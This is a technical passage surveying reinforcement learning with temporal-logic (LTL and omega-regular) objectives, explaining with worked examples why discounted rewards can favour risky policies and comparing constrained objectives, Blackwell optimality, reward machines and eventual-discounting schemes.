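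The proof requires equally successful policies to have nearly equal returns. In this tiny example, a reward that clearly favored the left room would break the tie and produce a good policy. But this is not a reliable fix in general, because a preference between two ways of succeeding caused the failure in the four-cell grid.

A different type of automaton can solve this problem. Hahn and colleagues list deterministic parity automata and suitable Büchi automata among those that allow faithful rewards. Converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton supplies the missing memory, though the number of states can grow factorially. The limit-deterministic Büchi automata from the first section have no Rabin pairs, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adopts them after calling a reward based on the Rabin condition "difficult, if not impossible".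 These automata need no penalty for the forbidden region. Entering it ends the accepting visits, and an objective that correctly scores infinitely recurring visits already counts that as failure.

Reward machines, which give the reward function a finite memory, don't remove the discounting problem. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) adapts Hahn and colleagues' counterexample to a robot that patrols an office. It argues that reward machines also lead to unintended behaviour because they discount the future, which in effect makes their horizon finite.

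### Limiting the probability instead

If the designer wants to limit the chance of ever entering B, the most direct method is to write that limit down:

maximise P(the agent visits A infinitely often)

subject to P(the agent never enters B) ≥ q

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) study a general form of this problem in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, where the constraint can also require recurring visits. For example, a robot might have to maximise its chance of servicing some locations forever, while keeping at least a given probability that it will keep returning to its charging station forever.

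In the crossing example, a designer could set q = 0.98 without knowing h. The fast loop has probability 0 of avoiding B forever, so the constraint excludes it for any h above 0. The slow loop after the crossing has probability 0.99 and is the best plan that meets the constraint. The robot still has to learn that the fast loop can crash, but the designer no longer has to translate that risk into a penalty.

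The constraint has to apply to the actual probability of a crash. Research on constrained decision problems more often limits an accumulated cost, and if that cost is discounted, later crashes again count for too little. With h = 0.0001, the fast loop would satisfy a limit of 0.01 expected discounted crashes, because it has only 0.0098.

### Why one fixed policy may not be enough

Without a constraint, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current product state is always optimal. Wagner and colleagues give two small examples where adding a constraint makes this false.

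In the first, the agent can stay in its initial state or leave. If it leaves, it ends up permanently in either the target or the forbidden state, with equal probability. The constraint is a 0.9 probability of never entering the forbidden state. The agent should therefore leave with a total probability of exactly 0.2, which gives it a 0.1 chance of reaching the target and a 0.1 chance of entering the forbidden state.

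No stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) can do this, even with random choices. If the agent leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, it will eventually leave with probability 1, and if it leaves with probability 0, it never will. The agent can instead randomise once, before the start, adopting the policy "always stay" with probability 0.8 and "leave" with probability 0.2. Wagner and colleagues call this a mixture of policies. If the designer demanded q = 0.995, the robot at the crossing would also need a mixture, and would have to set out with probability one half.

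A penalty couldn't produce this behaviour even if it applied to the undiscounted probability of disaster. With the target worth 1, the agent would leave for certain if the penalty were below 1 and stay for certain if it were above. At exactly 1, it would be indifferent between all probabilities of leaving, including the right one.

The second example also has a hub and two rooms. The agent now wants to visit one room infinitely often, but must also visit the other infinitely often with probability at least q. A deterministic stationary policy always chooses the same room. Randomising once between two such policies doesn't help, because every run would still neglect one of the rooms. Alternating between the rooms meets both requirements with probability 1. So does tossing a coin at every visit to the hub, which was certain to fail when the goal was to give up a room.

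Wagner and colleagues prove that whenever some policy meets the constraint, there is an optimal mixture of just two stationary policies, each of which may choose actions at random. If the agent has one extra bit of memory to record which of the two sets it visited last, some mixture of two deterministic policies is also optimal. For constrained discounted reward, a single stationary policy with random choices is enough.

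The proof shrinks each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) to a single state, where the agent can only leave by one of the exits or stay forever. An agent that stays can keep visiting every state of the component, so the outcome of staying depends only on whether the component contains states from both sets, only the first, only the second or neither. This reduces the problem to reaching certain final states with certain probabilities, which mixtures of two deterministic stationary policies were already known to solve.

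A mixture's guarantee holds only on average over the initial draw. In the first example, the overall risk of disaster is 10%, but an agent that has drawn "leave" proceeds despite a 50% risk. That may be acceptable to someone who owns a thousand robots, but the owner of a single robot may prefer a policy that never takes such a gamble, even though the robot would then never reach the target.

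## Can a discount factor closer to one, or a cleverer reward, solve the problem?

Most of the examples so far used γ = 0.99 and gave a fixed reward or penalty for each visit or crash. A designer could raise γ, or use a reward that depends on what the agent has already done. Raising γ corrects some of the wrong rankings, but only above a threshold that depends on the environment, and it never removes the preference for frequent visits. There is also a proof that no discounted reward, however clever, works under all transition probabilities, even if the goal is only to reach a target once.

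### What happens as γ approaches 1

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every γ between some threshold and 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, and the return of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two returns is also such a ratio, so two policies tie either at every γ or at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of these finitely many values, taken over all pairs of policies, the ranking stays the same, so the policy that ranks first there is Blackwell optimal.

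It also has the highest limit-average reward. A policy's discounted return times 1 − γ tends to its average reward per step as γ approaches 1, so a policy with a lower average has a lower return once γ is close enough to 1. The converse is false, because a policy can waste its first thousand steps without lowering its average.

In any fixed environment, raising γ eventually settles the ranking, but it's hard to tell when γ is high enough. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes how the values of γ from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times, even when there are only two policies to choose from. In one of their examples, one action returns 1 and the other returns 6γ − 8γ². The first action is better below γ = 1/4, worse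 between 1/4 and 1/2, and better again above 1/2. A designer who raises γ a few times and sees no change in the policy therefore can't conclude that the policy is final.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also give a formula for a value of γ that is always high enough. It requires the rewards and transition probabilities to be fractions with a known common denominator. For an environment with four states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives a γ within about 10⁻⁹¹ of 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the true threshold is usually much lower. Linear programming can still solve such a problem in polynomial time if the probabilities are known, but a learner doesn't know them.

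Estimating the probabilities first doesn't fully solve this. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, point out that the threshold can jump when the environment changes by an arbitrarily small amount. For example, suppose plan X collects an extra reward of 1 at the start, and plan Y otherwise collects θ more than X at every step. Y has the higher return when γ is above 1 − θ, so the threshold approaches 1 as θ shrinks. But if θ is exactly 0, X is better at every γ. No finite amount of noisy data can show that θ is exactly 0 rather than tiny.

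Boone and Tuynman construct a learning algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to 0. They also prove that a learner can certify its answer after finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman optimality conditions. In other environments, the learner may find the right policy but never be able to confirm it. These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes jammed doors and crashes.

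A γ very close to 1 can also fail for numerical reasons. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that at finite precision, the computed values are then nearly equal to their limits, which may not distinguish a Blackwell-optimal policy from a slightly worse one. They recommend a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1, which again requires some idea of where the threshold is.

### A choice that every γ gets wrong

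Even an exactly computed Blackwell-optimal policy can be the wrong one, because more frequent visits still raise the average reward. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, action A guarantees a visit at every second step, so its average reward is 1/2. Action B has probability α of leading to a visit at every step, so its average reward is α. If α is 0.9, the Blackwell-optimal choice is B, which fails one time in ten.

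A low γ doesn't help either if A's visits come one step later, because B then has the higher return at every γ when α is above 1/2, as the second section showed.

Longer laps make this worse. Suppose the certain plan makes one visit at the end of every lap of m steps, and the risky plan, if it works, makes a visit at every step. The certain plan has the higher return only when

α < γᵐ⁻¹ / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵐ⁻¹)

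The denominator has m terms. The last one equals the numerator and the others are larger, so the fraction is always below 1/m. With ten-step laps, the agent prefers a plan that fails nine times out of ten, whatever γ is:

| γ | Return of the certain plan (ten-step laps) | Return of the plan that succeeds with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.55 | 10 |
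| 0.999 | 99.55 | 100 |

Raising γ does cure the other two causes of failure in a fixed environment. A finite delay doesn't change the average reward, and a run whose visits stop has an average of 0. In the previous section's choice between two loops, the fast loop crashes with probability h per step, so it is certain to crash eventually. The slow loop has the higher return, without any penalty, as soon as

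γ⁹ > 1 − h

For h = 0.001, this means γ must be above 0.99989, and for h = 0.00001, above 0.9999989. The designer now needs h to set γ instead of a penalty.

### Reaching a target once

To satisfy F goal, the agent only has to reach the target once, so frequency doesn't matter. If it receives a reward of 1 on its first arrival and nothing else, a plan's return is the average of γᵀ, where T is the arrival step and runs that never arrive count as 0. As γ approaches 1, this average rises to the probability of reaching the target. With a high enough γ, the plan with the highest return therefore always has the best possible chance of reaching the target.

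How high depends on how long the best plan can take. Suppose the sure route to the target uses a lift that comes with probability h at each step. The return of this route is

γh / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With h = 0.001, the average wait is 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, the return is only 0.090, so the agent would rather take an immediate gamble with a 10% chance of success. To beat an immediate gamble with chance p, the sure route needs

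γ > p / (p + (1 − p)h)

For p = 0.9, γ has to be above 0.99989, which means an effective horizon of about 9,000 steps, nine times the average wait. For p = 0.99, the horizon has to be 99 times the average wait. Any γ the designer picks is therefore too low if the lift is slow enough. A higher γ also slows learning. At 0.99989, repeated Bellman updates take about 41,000 rounds to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error, compared with 460 at 0.99.

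This is much less of a problem if the task has a time limit. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that end after at most H steps, with a reward of 1 for success. They write the return of a policy as

p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)) + a remainder

where p is the chance of success and L is the average length of a successful run. The remainder is at most (1 − γ)² times a constant that depends only on H. When γ is close enough to 1, p decides between policies, and L matters only between policies with the same p. A Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore one of the most reliable, and the fastest among those.

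In an example based on one from Ayoub and colleagues, one policy succeeds at step 2 with probability 0.9, and another always succeeds, at step 3 or step 4 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher return for any γ above 0.932. Ayoub and colleagues apply the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering maths questions. They discount only the reasoning, and the models learn to give much shorter responses with about the same accuracy. The approach suits this task because responses, unlike patrols, have a maximum length.

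### What a reward without memory can express

The other option is to change the reward. The standard reward is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks such rewards can express in a fixed, known environment. In one version of the question, the designer lists the acceptable deterministic policies, and the reward must make exactly those optimal.

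Sometimes no Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. One example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. The reason is easier to see in a smaller example, with two states and the same two actions in each, where the agent has to choose a different action in each state. It can do this in two ways. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too, even though it fails the task.

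Some of the counterexamples are less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that one would require the reward to distinguish between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Still, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments and found some that were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several rewards at once removes the restriction, since for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can characterise it.

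A designer who needs only one good policy faces no such obstacle. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. For every LTL goal in every known environment, the product MDP has a policy of this kind that maximises the probability of satisfying the goal, so some discounted reward on the product MDP makes that policy optimal. For instance, the designer could reward the agent for following that policy, but would already have to know the policy to write down the reward.

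Skalse and Abate mostly require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They prove that if a task combines several discounted returns, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the combination is a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes two rules. The first is to maximise one return and use another to break ties, which resembles the rule for the Everest climbers. The second is to maximise one return while keeping another above a minimum, which resembles the constraints in the previous section. In a fixed environment, a weighted sum can still have the same best policy as the tie-breaking rule if the weight on the second return is small enough, but it will put some of the worse policies in the wrong order.

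Another of their theorems rules out a natural fix for the frequency problem. When γ is at least 0.5, no change to a Markov reward can make each extra visit count for less while keeping the ranking of individual runs. This is because any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs in the same order give returns that differ only by a constant and a change of scale.

For a learner, the most important results concern several environments at once. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward that expresses it in all of them. Skalse and Abate find the same for instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't apply to LTL formulas, which concern only what actually happens. But the designer of a learning agent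 has the same difficulty, because the transition probabilities are unknown and the reward has to work whatever they are.

### Adding memory

Some goals need a reward with memory even in a trivial environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. From its usual location, the car can stay put or drive to the station and come back. Suppose a discounted Markov reward makes some plan with exactly one visit optimal. That plan uses both actions in the same state, so both must be optimal there. Then staying put forever is also optimal, as is driving to the station every time, although both break the goal.

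A reward machine solves this. It has a finite set of memory states, including an initial state, and a rule that updates the memory after every step. Each memory state has its own reward function. The petrol station needs only three memory states, for no visits yet, one visit, and more than one. The machine can give a reward of 1 at every step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise. The obvious recipe from the first section is also a reward machine, with the automaton as its memory.

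Reward machines still discount the future. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* therefore adds ordinary rewards to a Büchi automaton, so the automaton's acceptance condition defines the long-run requirement.

### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no amount of memory overcomes discounting when the transition probabilities are unknown. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a computable rule that produces a reward from the states, actions, labels and goal, without using the transition probabilities. For any transition probabilities, every policy that is optimal for the reward must also maximize the probability of satisfying the goal.

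Their first theorem states that no such translation to discounted reward exists, even for the goal of reaching a target. The proof uses an environment where the agent chooses once between two actions. The direct action leads to the target with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The other action leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves to the target with probability h at each step. Suppose someone has fixed a γ and a per-step reward between 0 and 1 that may depend on the entire history.

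1. Set p = 1 and h = 0. The direct action now always succeeds and the waiting room never leads anywhere. A correct reward must give the direct run a higher return than endless waiting, by some margin ε.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε/2.
3. Make h positive, but so small that the agent almost certainly spends the first t steps in the waiting room. Such a run is identical to endless waiting for t steps, so its return is at most ε/2 higher. With h small enough, the rare early exits add at most another ε/8 to the average.
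4. Lower p a little, so that the direct action still has the higher return.

The agent now chooses the direct action, which fails with probability 1 − p. The waiting room would have led to the target with probability 1, because the agent has a positive chance of leaving at every step and so eventually leaves.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent receives 1 at every time step from its arrival onwards. The direct run returns 100 and endless waiting returns 0, so ε is 100 and t is 69. For the last two steps, h = 0.0019 and p = 0.75 work. The direct action then returns 75 and the waiting room only 15.8, so the agent chooses the direct action and accepts a 25% risk of failure that it could have avoided entirely by waiting.

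Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety goals. In the first case, the waiting room is safe forever and the direct action always enters the forbidden region, so the reward has to favour waiting. In the second case, each step in the waiting room has a tiny chance of leading to the forbidden region, and the direct action has a small chance of permanent safety. Waiting is now certain to break the goal eventually, but it still has the higher return.

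The theorem shows that no single choice of reward and γ is right for all transition probabilities, because once both are fixed, there are transition probabilities for which they fail. We can still choose a reward for each particular environment, and we have just seen that a suitable one always exists. We can also raise γ for a particular environment, which works for reaching goals.

The theorem also requires bounded rewards. If the agent received γ⁻ᵗ for a first arrival at step t, the reward would cancel the discount, and the expected return would equal the satisfaction probability. But this reward grows without limit as the arrival gets later, and the usual guarantees for discounted learning assume bounded rewards.

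Finally, the theorem concerns discounted sums only. Alur and colleagues show that reaching and safety goals do have optimality-preserving translations to limit-average reward.

### Changing the environment as well

A translation leaves the environment unchanged. Alur and colleagues also define a looser kind of reduction, called a step-wise sampling-based reduction, which can change it. This reduction is like a wrapper around a simulator. At each step, the wrapper either moves by its own rules or takes one step in the original environment and updates some extra memory. Its rules must not depend on the transition probabilities, and it doesn't need to know them because it samples from the original environment. Once the agent has learned a policy for the altered environment, the reduction converts it into a policy for the original one.

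The product MDP is a reduction of this kind. Other reductions add a new final state. In the 2018 method of Hahn and colleagues, each accepting visit moves the agent to a final state with probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises its chance of reaching that state. A run with infinitely many accepting visits reaches it with probability 1. A run with only finitely many might also reach it, so λ has to be close enough to 1 to make this unlikely.

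How close depends on the environment. Take the fast loop with a visit at every step and a crash probability of h. The agent reaches the final state before it crashes with probability

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − h))

For λ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, the fast loop's discounted value is 0.91, although the loop satisfies the goal with probability 0. If the only alternative is a safe loop that the agent enters with probability 0.9, it chooses the fast loop. It chooses correctly if λ is above 0.9911, but for h = 0.0001, λ has to be above 0.9991. Alur and colleagues report that practitioners simply use a large default value for λ. They describe the same limitation in a 2020 method by Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses one discount factor in accepting states and a larger one elsewhere.

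They therefore leave open whether LTL can be reduced to discounted or limit-average reward in a way that preserves optimality and doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The 2022 impossibility result of Hahn and colleagues, described in the previous section, doesn't resolve this question, because it concerns rewards based on a Rabin automaton without extra memory, and its definition allows parameters that depend on the environment.

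A cleverer reward can solve the problem if the agent maximizes limit-average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* constructs a suitable reward machine for every LTL goal without using the transition probabilities. Combining a reward machine with the environment is a step-wise reduction.

Neither a discount factor closer to one nor a cleverer discounted reward appears to solve the problem, as an example that Alur and colleagues use for another purpose shows. An agent in a safe room can wait or jump. If the room is sealed, waiting is safe forever and jumping always ends in the forbidden region. If the room is leaky, each step of waiting has a tiny probability δ of ending in the forbidden region, while jumping leads to permanent safety with probability δ and otherwise to the forbidden region. The agent should never jump in the sealed room, but it should jump at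 once in the leaky room, because waiting there forever is certain to fail.

Suppose a reduction turned both rooms into discounted problems without using the probabilities. Discounted returns change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, and the altered environment has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on its current state. So for a small enough δ, some policy that is optimal for the leaky room must also be optimal for the sealed one. The reduction would convert that policy into one that is best in both original rooms, but no such policy exists. The argument assumes a finite altered environment and that every discount factor is fixed below 1, so it doesn't cover methods that leave some steps undiscounted.

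## What changes if visits are discounted and time is not?

If rewards are discounted only when the agent visits an accepting state, a patrol with laps of 40 steps has the same return as one with laps of 4 steps, and starting late does not lower the return. Several research groups proposed this between 2018 and 2023, in schemes that look different but have almost identical objectives. It removes two of the causes of failure, delay and frequency. Visits that eventually stop still earn some return, so the discount factor must still be high enough for the environment.

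### A small chance of stopping at every visit

The oldest version, the 2018 method of Hahn and colleagues from the previous section, has no discount factor. The agent maximises its chance of reaching a final state, and each accepting transition leads there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is the previous section's λ. The transition's other destinations share the remaining probability ζ in the same proportions as before.

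Let N be the number of accepting transitions that a run would make if nothing stopped it. The agent gets past each of them with probability ζ, so it reaches the final state with probability

1 − ζᴺ

The probability of reaching the final state is 1 if the run succeeds, because N, the number of accepting transitions, is then infinite. With ζ = 0.99, a run that would fail after 20 accepting transitions still has a 0.18 probability of reaching the final state before it fails.

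A policy's overall chance p of reaching the final state is therefore its satisfaction probability a plus a surplus from the failing runs. The surplus can't be large if ζ is close to 1, because N chances of 1 − ζ each add up to at most N(1 − ζ). Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into the states that it will visit forever. Failing runs make all their accepting transitions before they settle, so

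a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f

Some deterministic policy that depends only on the product state is optimal, and there are finitely many such policies. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best of them and the best one that is not optimal, and let F be the largest f of any of them. If (1 − ζ) · F is less than δ, the agent chooses correctly:

1. A suboptimal policy reaches the final state with probability at most a + (1 − ζ) · F.
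2. This is less than a + δ, which is at most the satisfaction probability of the best policy.
3. The best policy reaches the final state with at least that probability, so it ranks higher.

The previous section compared a fast loop with a safe loop that the agent enters with probability 0.9. For a crash probability of 0.001, the exact threshold was 0.9911. An agent in the fast loop makes 1,000 visits on average before it crashes, and the gap is 0.9, so the proof requires a ζ above 0.9991, which is stricter than necessary. The condition also depends on F and δ, which the designer can't calculate without the transition probabilities.

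If some policy succeeds with probability 1, no threshold is needed, and in theory every ζ strictly between 0 and 1 leads to an optimal policy. This is because a policy that succeeds with probability 1 also reaches the final state with probability 1, while any policy that sometimes fails has a positive chance of never reaching it.

### Ties and near-ties

When visits are discounted and time is not, waiting does not reduce the value an agent can still obtain. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions that both return to it, only one of them by an accepting transition. Both actions have value 1, because an agent that takes the non-accepting action can still choose the accepting one afterwards. But an agent that breaks the tie in favor of the non-accepting action every time never makes a visit. Ordinary discounting would make the accepting action strictly better,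 because it would multiply the value of the non-accepting one by γ for the wasted step.

Mungojerrie, the software by Hahn and colleagues, breaks ties by choosing at random among all actions with the highest value. In the example, the agent then takes the accepting action infinitely often with probability 1.

Random tie-breaking also explains what Hahn and colleagues found in their experiment with the deferred model from the second section, where one chain of states offers only temporary visits and the other leads to permanent success. They trained the agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps using Q-learning, which applies the Bellman update to one observed step at a time, and averaged five experiments for each value of ζ. At low values of ζ, the learner assigned the two chains equal value and picked one at random, which gave a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As ζ rose, the probability jumped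 to 1.

The second chain succeeds with certainty, so every ζ should have worked in theory. The jump is a numerical effect. If the failing chain has 20 accepting transitions, its chance of reaching the final state is 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.18 at ζ = 0.99. Estimates from a limited number of episodes can't distinguish 0.999999 from 1. Even after the learner had begun to choose correctly, its estimate for the failing chain kept falling as ζ increased, reaching 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

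Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with 3 to 122 states. A model checker, given the transition probabilities, confirmed the learner's maximum satisfaction probability on each. The models included riskReward and the four-cell grid, the two counterexamples to the Rabin rewards. The results are encouraging, though all the environments are tiny.

### Two discount factors

In the 2018 method, the agent receives its only reward when it reaches the final state. At ζ = 0.99, this takes 100 accepting visits on average, or about 1,000 steps if each lap is ten steps long.

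Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reward every accepting visit instead. In an accepting state, the agent receives 1 − γ_B, and all later rewards shrink by the factor γ_B. In any other state, it receives nothing, and later rewards shrink by a factor γ that is much closer to 1. An agent that is in an accepting state at every step has the return

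(1 − γ_B) · (1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1

and no run can have a higher one.

Now suppose the agent spends n steps elsewhere between one accepting visit and the next. Counted from an accepting visit, its return is

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γⁿ)

When both factors are close to 1, the return is roughly 1 / (1 + n · ρ), where ρ = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B). Bozkurt and colleagues require ρ to approach 0 as γ approaches 1. The designer could, for example, set 1 − γ_B to the square root of 1 − γ. Letting both factors approach 1 at the same rate isn't enough. If the two factors were equal, the return would approach 1/(n + 1), which is the average number of visits per step, and the agent would again gamble for more frequent visits.

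Under this condition, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value v of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability a. Their proof puts v between two bounds:

γᵐ · w · a ≤ v ≤ a + (1 − γ_Bᵏ) · (1 − a)

Here m is the expected number of steps before a successful run reaches an accepting state that it will keep revisiting, and w is the lowest value of any such state. The number k is the expected number of steps before a failing run settles where there are no accepting states. The bounds have a separate term for each of the three causes of failure described in the second section. The factor γᵐ accounts for the loss from delay, w falls below 1 when visits are infrequent, and 1 − γ_Bᵏ limits what a run can earn from visits that eventually stop. As γ approaches 1, γᵐ and w approach 1, and 1 − γ_Bᵏ approaches 0.

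Since there are finitely many policies to compare, the highest-ranked one must be optimal once γ is above some threshold. The proof doesn't give a usable formula for this threshold.

Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments, so ρ is 0.001. A patrol with ten-step laps then has a return of 0.99, but one with thousand-step laps has a return of 0.50. An agent facing thousand-step laps would instead prefer a gamble with a slightly better than even chance of a visit at every step.

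Their test environments, two 20-cell grids with unreliable moves, are too small for laps of that length. In the first, a robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there. The shortest route from one corner had a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a detour that succeeds with probability 1. In the second, the robot had to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger between checks, alert an adult if the baby woke up, and never enter a danger zone. The automaton for this goal has 47 states, so the product MDP has 940.

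### Four schemes, one return

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, found a simpler way to reward every visit. They keep the final state from 2018 but give the agent a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, without discounting. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can end only once. The chance of reaching the final state is therefore 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions, so

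expected total reward = p / (1 − ζ)

The new objective ranks all policies as the old one did, and the guarantees still hold. But the first reward now comes at the first visit.

The random stopping is also unnecessary. With it, an agent gets past its first i accepting transitions with probability ζⁱ. An agent that never stops but receives ζⁱ for the next accepting transition has the same expected total reward. Hahn and colleagues summarize this rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

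Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues proposed three years later, maximises

E[ Σ Γᵢ · 1(automaton in an accepting state at step i) ]

where Γᵢ is a product with one factor for every earlier step. The factor is γ if the automaton was in an accepting state at that step and 1 if it was not. So Γᵢ is simply γ raised to the number of accepting visits before step i. The first visit earns 1, the second γ and the third γ², however far apart they are, and a run with N visits earns

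1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

This is the return from Hahn and colleagues' 2020 paper, with γ in place of ζ. The only other difference is that Hahn and colleagues mark transitions as accepting, while Voloshin and colleagues mark states.

Both papers present their scheme as a simplification of the one with two discount factors. If Bozkurt and colleagues set γ to 1, their return also becomes the same sum, multiplied by 1 − γ_B. They keep γ below 1 because the Bellman equation can have several solutions when γ is exactly 1, as *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows.

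| Scheme | What the agent receives | Cost of a step without a visit | Expected return of a run with N accepting visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahn and colleagues, 2018 | 1 on reaching the final state | none | 1 − ζᴺ |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | 1 − γ_B at every visit | a factor γ | at most 1 − γ_Bᴺ |
| Hahn and colleagues, 2020 | 1, ζ, ζ², … at successive visits | none | (1 − ζᴺ) / (1 − ζ) |
| Voloshin and colleagues | 1, γ, γ², … at successive visits | none | (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ) |

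### How much success can the agent lose?

Multiply the return of eventual discounting by 1 − γ, and call the result the scaled value. A successful run has a scaled value of 1, and a failing run with N visits has a scaled value of 1 − γᴺ, which is at most N · log(1/γ), using the natural logarithm. Let O be the expected number of accepting visits on a policy's failing runs. For every policy,

a ≤ scaled value ≤ a + log(1/γ) · O

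The agent chooses the policy with the highest scaled value. That value is at least as high as the scaled value of the policy most likely to succeed, which is at least the best possible satisfaction probability. The chosen policy's scaled value can exceed its own satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ) · O, so its satisfaction probability is at most log(1/γ) · O below the best possible.

Voloshin and colleagues' published theorem bounds the shortfall by 2 · log(1/γ) times the largest O of any policy. The factor of 2 is unnecessary. They apply the error term to both policies, although their inequalities allow an error in only one direction. Suppose the highest average number of visits in any policy's failing runs is 100. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, the published bound needs a γ of about 0.99995, while the tighter bound without the 2 needs about 0.9999. At γ = 0.99, both bounds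 are above 1 and therefore uninformative.

The 2018 theorem by Hahn and colleagues guarantees an optimal policy, but only if ζ is high enough for the gap δ, which may be tiny. Voloshin and colleagues don't need to know the gap. If two policies are almost equally likely to succeed, the agent may choose the worse one, but this barely lowers its chance of success.

The bound can still be vacuous. A policy that takes a fatal action with probability ε at every accepting visit makes about 1/ε visits before it fails. If ε can be arbitrarily small, there is no largest O. This isn't a problem in a finite MDP, because the agent can restrict itself to deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. With continuous actions, this restriction may not solve the problem.

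Suppose a machine has a dial that sets the crash probability h per visit to any value above 0. The machine eventually crashes at every setting. The only alternative is a safe plan that succeeds with probability 0.9. At γ = 0.9999, a setting of h = 0.00001 has a scaled value of 0.91, so the agent prefers the machine to the safe plan. For any higher γ, some smaller h has the same effect.

Voloshin and colleagues describe such policies as indistinguishable from the best ones "until the heat death of the universe". They also note that computers have finite precision, so in practice the number of policies and the bound are both finite. But the bound may still be useless. If ε can be as small as 10⁻¹⁵, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires a γ so close to 1 that standard double-precision arithmetic would round it to 1.

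Their experiments don't show how much eventual discounting helps, because they compare training with and without a separate technique, counterfactual replay.

### The earlier examples again

The examples in the next table come from the second and third sections, and all use γ = 0.99. The better plan comes first in each pair.

| Better plan, worse plan | Ordinary discounted returns | Scaled values with eventual discounting |
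|---|---|---|
| Certain visits at every second step (A); visits at every step with probability 0.9 (B) | 50, 90 | 1, 0.9 |
| Long corridor; short corridor behind a door that jams with probability 0.85 | 3.0, 3.8 | 1, 0.15 |
| Certain success after 100 steps; immediate success with probability 0.4 | 36.6, 40 | 1, 0.4 |
| Slow loop; fast loop with a crash probability of 0.001 per step | 10.5, 91 | 1, 0.91 |
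| Permanent success after 69 steps; 69 visits, then certain failure | 49.98, 50.02 | 1, 0.50 |
| Immediate success with probability 0.5; 20 visits, then a 0.4 chance of continuing forever | 50, 50.9 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Ordinary discounting gets every row wrong, while eventual discounting gets only the last one wrong. In the first three rows, a failing run makes no visits, so the scaled value equals the satisfaction probability at every γ, and A beats B as long as B can fail. Eventual discounting also gets the next two rows right at every γ, because the better plan is certain to succeed.

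In the last row, the better plan can also fail, and the worse plan collects 20 visits before its failures. The worse plan's scaled value is 1 − 0.6 · γ²⁰, which falls below the better plan's 0.5 only when γ is above 0.991. At γ = 0.99, the agent therefore chooses the worse plan, which reduces its probability of success by 0.1. The tighter bound allows a loss of 0.20 here, and the published one allows 0.40.

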